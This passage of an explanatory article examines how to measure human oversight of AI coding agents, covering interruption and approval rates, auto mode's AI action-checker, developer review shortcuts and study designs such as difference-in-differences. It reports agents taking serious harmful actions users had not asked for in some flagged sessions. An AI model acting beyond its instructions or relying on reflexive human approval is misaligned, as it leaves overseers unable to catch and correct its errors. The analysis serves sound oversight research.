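Something other than experience may explain the pattern. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and more cautious people may have used the agent less or given up. Following the same people over time would separate these explanations. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may have changed a default setting they disliked.

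An interruption also doesn't mean the user has noticed an error. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help.

Suppose four people each complete 100 turns with the agent:

| User | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions | Wrong turns interrupted | Share of wrong turns caught |
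|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 10 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Experienced and more alert | 10 | 9 | 8 | 80% |
| Experienced, with harder tasks | 30 | 9 | 8 | 27% |
| Experienced and impatient | 10 | 9 | 2 | 20% |

Usage records contain only the number of interruptions. All three experienced users interrupt the agent the same number of times, but one of them oversees it twice as well as the new user, and the other two do worse.

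A fall in interruptions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent needed less help, which is plausible. But the company has also interpreted an increase in interruptions by customers as a good sign. Either change could be good, depending on how many errors there were to catch.

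### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, because most requests were probably harmless. As a better test, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

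As part of its case for "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

The stakes in this comparison were real, but people were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, including 63 with serious harm in each. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the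 two modes were equally safe.

### How developers describe their oversight

Logs don't record what people were thinking when they approved something. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at work. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects, so twelve of the 17 came from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

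The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with it, often dividing the job into small pieces. Some watched the agent in real time, but this was rare. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Most of the developers' accounts concerned the fourth kind, reviewing the result afterwards.

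The interview findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's view that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the period Anthropic studied, and tasks may have become longer since then. Also, a user who interrupts 9% of turns isn't necessarily watching the rest.

Developers also described taking shortcuts in their reviews. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results or skimmed the code. One had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading all the lines and deciding they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

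The attention to plans fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than permission requests. Reviewing a plan can prevent a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code, but it can't reveal a mistake the agent makes later. Relying on tests can also leave mistakes unnoticed. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the defects that the automatic check did not expose.

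Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody has time to inspect everything an agent does. One developer said he read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Checking less is sensible when mistakes have less serious consequences, but interviews can't show whether people judge those consequences correctly.

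### Staggered releases as experiments

A company that releases a feature to some users before others creates a temporary comparison group. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (later group after − later group before)

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to code reviewers in one office in March and in another in June. Reviewers in the first office found 50 defects a month before March and 44 afterwards. Over the same months, the number in the second office rose from 40 to 42. The estimated effect is −6 − 2 = −8 defects a month. The offices can start at different levels, because the method compares only changes.

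The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. This assumption fails if the company starts with an office whose work is already changing. Similar trends before the release are reassuring, but another change could still affect one office in the same month. The safest approach is to randomize the order in which offices get the release.

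People must also not change their behaviour in anticipation of the release, and the early group must not affect the later one. For example, if colleagues without AI spend more time reviewing AI-written code, they have less time to write their own, which makes AI look more productive than it is. Researchers also need to know who used the feature and when. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses traces such as branch names to infer when open-source projects adopted coding agents, so a project that used an agent without leaving a trace could be counted as a non-user.

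A sudden ban can also serve as an experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) gives Italy's ban on ChatGPT as an example. A national ban is useful because individual programmers do not choose it, though some may find ways around it. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), such studies can attribute a difference to the AI only if access is effectively random.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of records from a software company whose technology chief had told developers to double their output with AI. Developers chose when to start using it, and early users had already been far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer's output before and after starting and subtracting the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

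In the main analysis, output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and to about 1.5 times its earlier level after heavy use. Estimates of the average effect ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Everyone's output rose in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of this increase came from AI. By then few developers still worked without AI, and only 36 were doing so after the last model release in the study.

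Reviewers could not keep up with the number of proposed code changes, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Since the total tripled, these percentages imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

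The whole company got automated review at about the same time, so He and colleagues had no comparison group for measuring its effect on oversight. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure misses defects that nobody has found.

Anthropic's switch to auto mode could make a better experiment on oversight. The company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but at first left it optional for large organisations. Anthropic could compare how much harm rates changed in the two groups, if those rates had been following similar trends before the switch and its systems detected harm equally well in both. It would need to include everyone on each plan, even people who turned auto mode off.

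### What people say about checking

Surveys can show how common a behaviour is among people who don't appear in software companies' records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about 4% said they did so daily. The institute also surveyed 2,499 adults about political information, and 13% of the eligible voters said they had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

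With random samples of these sizes, the margins of error would be about 2 points for the one-third figure and 1.3 points for the 13%. The results suggest that millions of people use AI in these ways, which no experiment could establish. But they don't show whether people checked what the chatbots told them.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Fewer than half of the respondents were willing to trust AI. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

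These figures are hard to compare with company records, because the survey counts people, He and colleagues count code changes, and Anthropic counts permission requests. Someone who skips one check in a hundred could be among the 66% but would barely affect the records. Records can also make people look less careful than they are. A developer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and approves the change without comment leaves the same log entry as one who approves it without reading it.

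People may also misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that what developers report may not match what they produce. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how much of the AI's work they checked last week and comparing their answers with their logs. The logs would need to record whether they opened the relevant files and for how long, not just whether they clicked "approve".

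### Estimating missed errors in real use

Usage records cover real work over long periods. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to a later Anthropic report. Records can't show what share of errors people catch, but a company could estimate it by having experts audit a random sample of past decisions.

Suppose users approve 97,000 of an agent's requests and refuse 3,000. Experts examine 1,000 of the approved requests and judge 10 of them harmful, which implies about 970 harmful approvals in total. They also examine 300 of the refused requests and judge 150 harmful, which implies about 1,500 harmful requests refused. Then

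share of harmful requests refused = 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 970) = 61%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 harmful approvals. Chance variation in that number alone means the true share could be between about 46% and 76%. Auditing more approved requests would narrow the range. The experts may also miss errors or, like the ARIA annotators, be unable to decide.

Researchers outside the company usually can't do such an audit. He and colleagues had access under an agreement that keeps the company anonymous, and they can't share the data. Anthropic's own researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to classify them. When they checked its labels for a related measure, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. An outside auditor could work with users who agree to share their sessions, but those users may be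 more careful than the ones who refuse.
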